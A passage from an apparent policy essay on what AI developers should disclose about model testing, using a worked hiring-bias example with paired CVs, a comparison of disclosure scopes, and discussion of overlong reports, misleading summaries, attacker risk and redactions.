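d = (b − c)/n and s = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

and the 95% interval runs from about d − 1.96s to d + 1.96s. For career gaps, the model recommended only the applicant without the gap in 132 pairs, and only the applicant with the gap in 48. So d is 84/1,200, or 7.0 points, and s is 1.1 points.

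The firm can act on almost every line. It can add the instruction about career gaps, or remove employment dates before the model sees them. It should not treat the small difference under the one-line prompt as proof of fairness, because its own prompt is probably more like the longer one. It should test for age first, because the developer's result there is worrying but very imprecise. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it from 15 points to 3 takes about 25 times as many pairs, or 1,000. The firm also has to test what happens when its tool submits many CVs at once.

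How much of this the firm would receive depends on the scope of the developer's duty:

| Scope | How the entry would read |
|---|---|
| Intended | "Intended uses: summarising documents, translation, data analysis." It would not mention hiring. |
| Known | "An employee noticed that the model gives lower scores to CVs with a two-year career gap. We have not measured the size of the difference. We have not tested for differences by gender, age, ethnicity or disability." |
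| Discoverable | The full entry above, as far as a court or regulator would consider those tests part of a reasonable investigation. |

A developer could easily leave out the last sentence of the known version, because it describes the developer's testing rather than the model. Without that sentence, the firm might see no mention of gender and assume that the developer had looked and found nothing. A legislator who chooses a known scope should therefore require the sentence explicitly. The developer always knows what it has not tested, so writing it down takes almost no effort.

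Even the discoverable version leaves much unknown. A regulator might think it reasonable to expect a larger test for age, because the pilot raised concerns, but not a test for every language and type of job. In the EU, the developer would have to write such an entry on its own initiative, because the Code of Practice's documentation form has no field for most of it.

### Length, false reassurance and attackers

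Many readers already have too much to read. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised Anthropic for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information it did not have to disclose, but pointed out that this meant another 186 pages to read every so often. A firm with a dozen employees will not read them, but it could read the entry above in two minutes. The developer could publish the test materials separately for those who want them. It would still have to decide which uses deserve an entry. If it chose the uses with the most customers, a firm with an unusual product would not get an entry unless it asked for one.

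A careful entry may also make people overconfident. Somebody in the small firm's sales department will want to put "tested for gender bias" on the website, which would be true but misleading. Qualifications easily disappear when people summarise a finding. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only "around twice as quickly".

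The developer can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by publishing each result next to its conditions and a list of what was not tested, and by requiring customers who quote the result to quote those too. If the developer publishes nothing, many customers will assume that the model has no serious problem with hiring, which is a worse mistake because they will have no figures to correct it with.

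Whether an entry helps attackers depends on its subject. An applicant who read the entry above might disguise a career gap, which would mostly undo the model's own error. An entry on writing exploits is much riskier, so the developer can publish that the model has the skill, how often it succeeded and under what general conditions, but give the successful prompts only to authorities and outside reviewers. Customers can protect their networks without knowing those prompts.

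Developers may be tempted to cite security to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing or commercially valuable. Anthropic gave METR a commercial reason for its redactions, and METR had secured in advance the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended significantly on them. In their own entries, developers could likewise mark each omission, give the reason for it, and state whether the missing material would change the conclusion.
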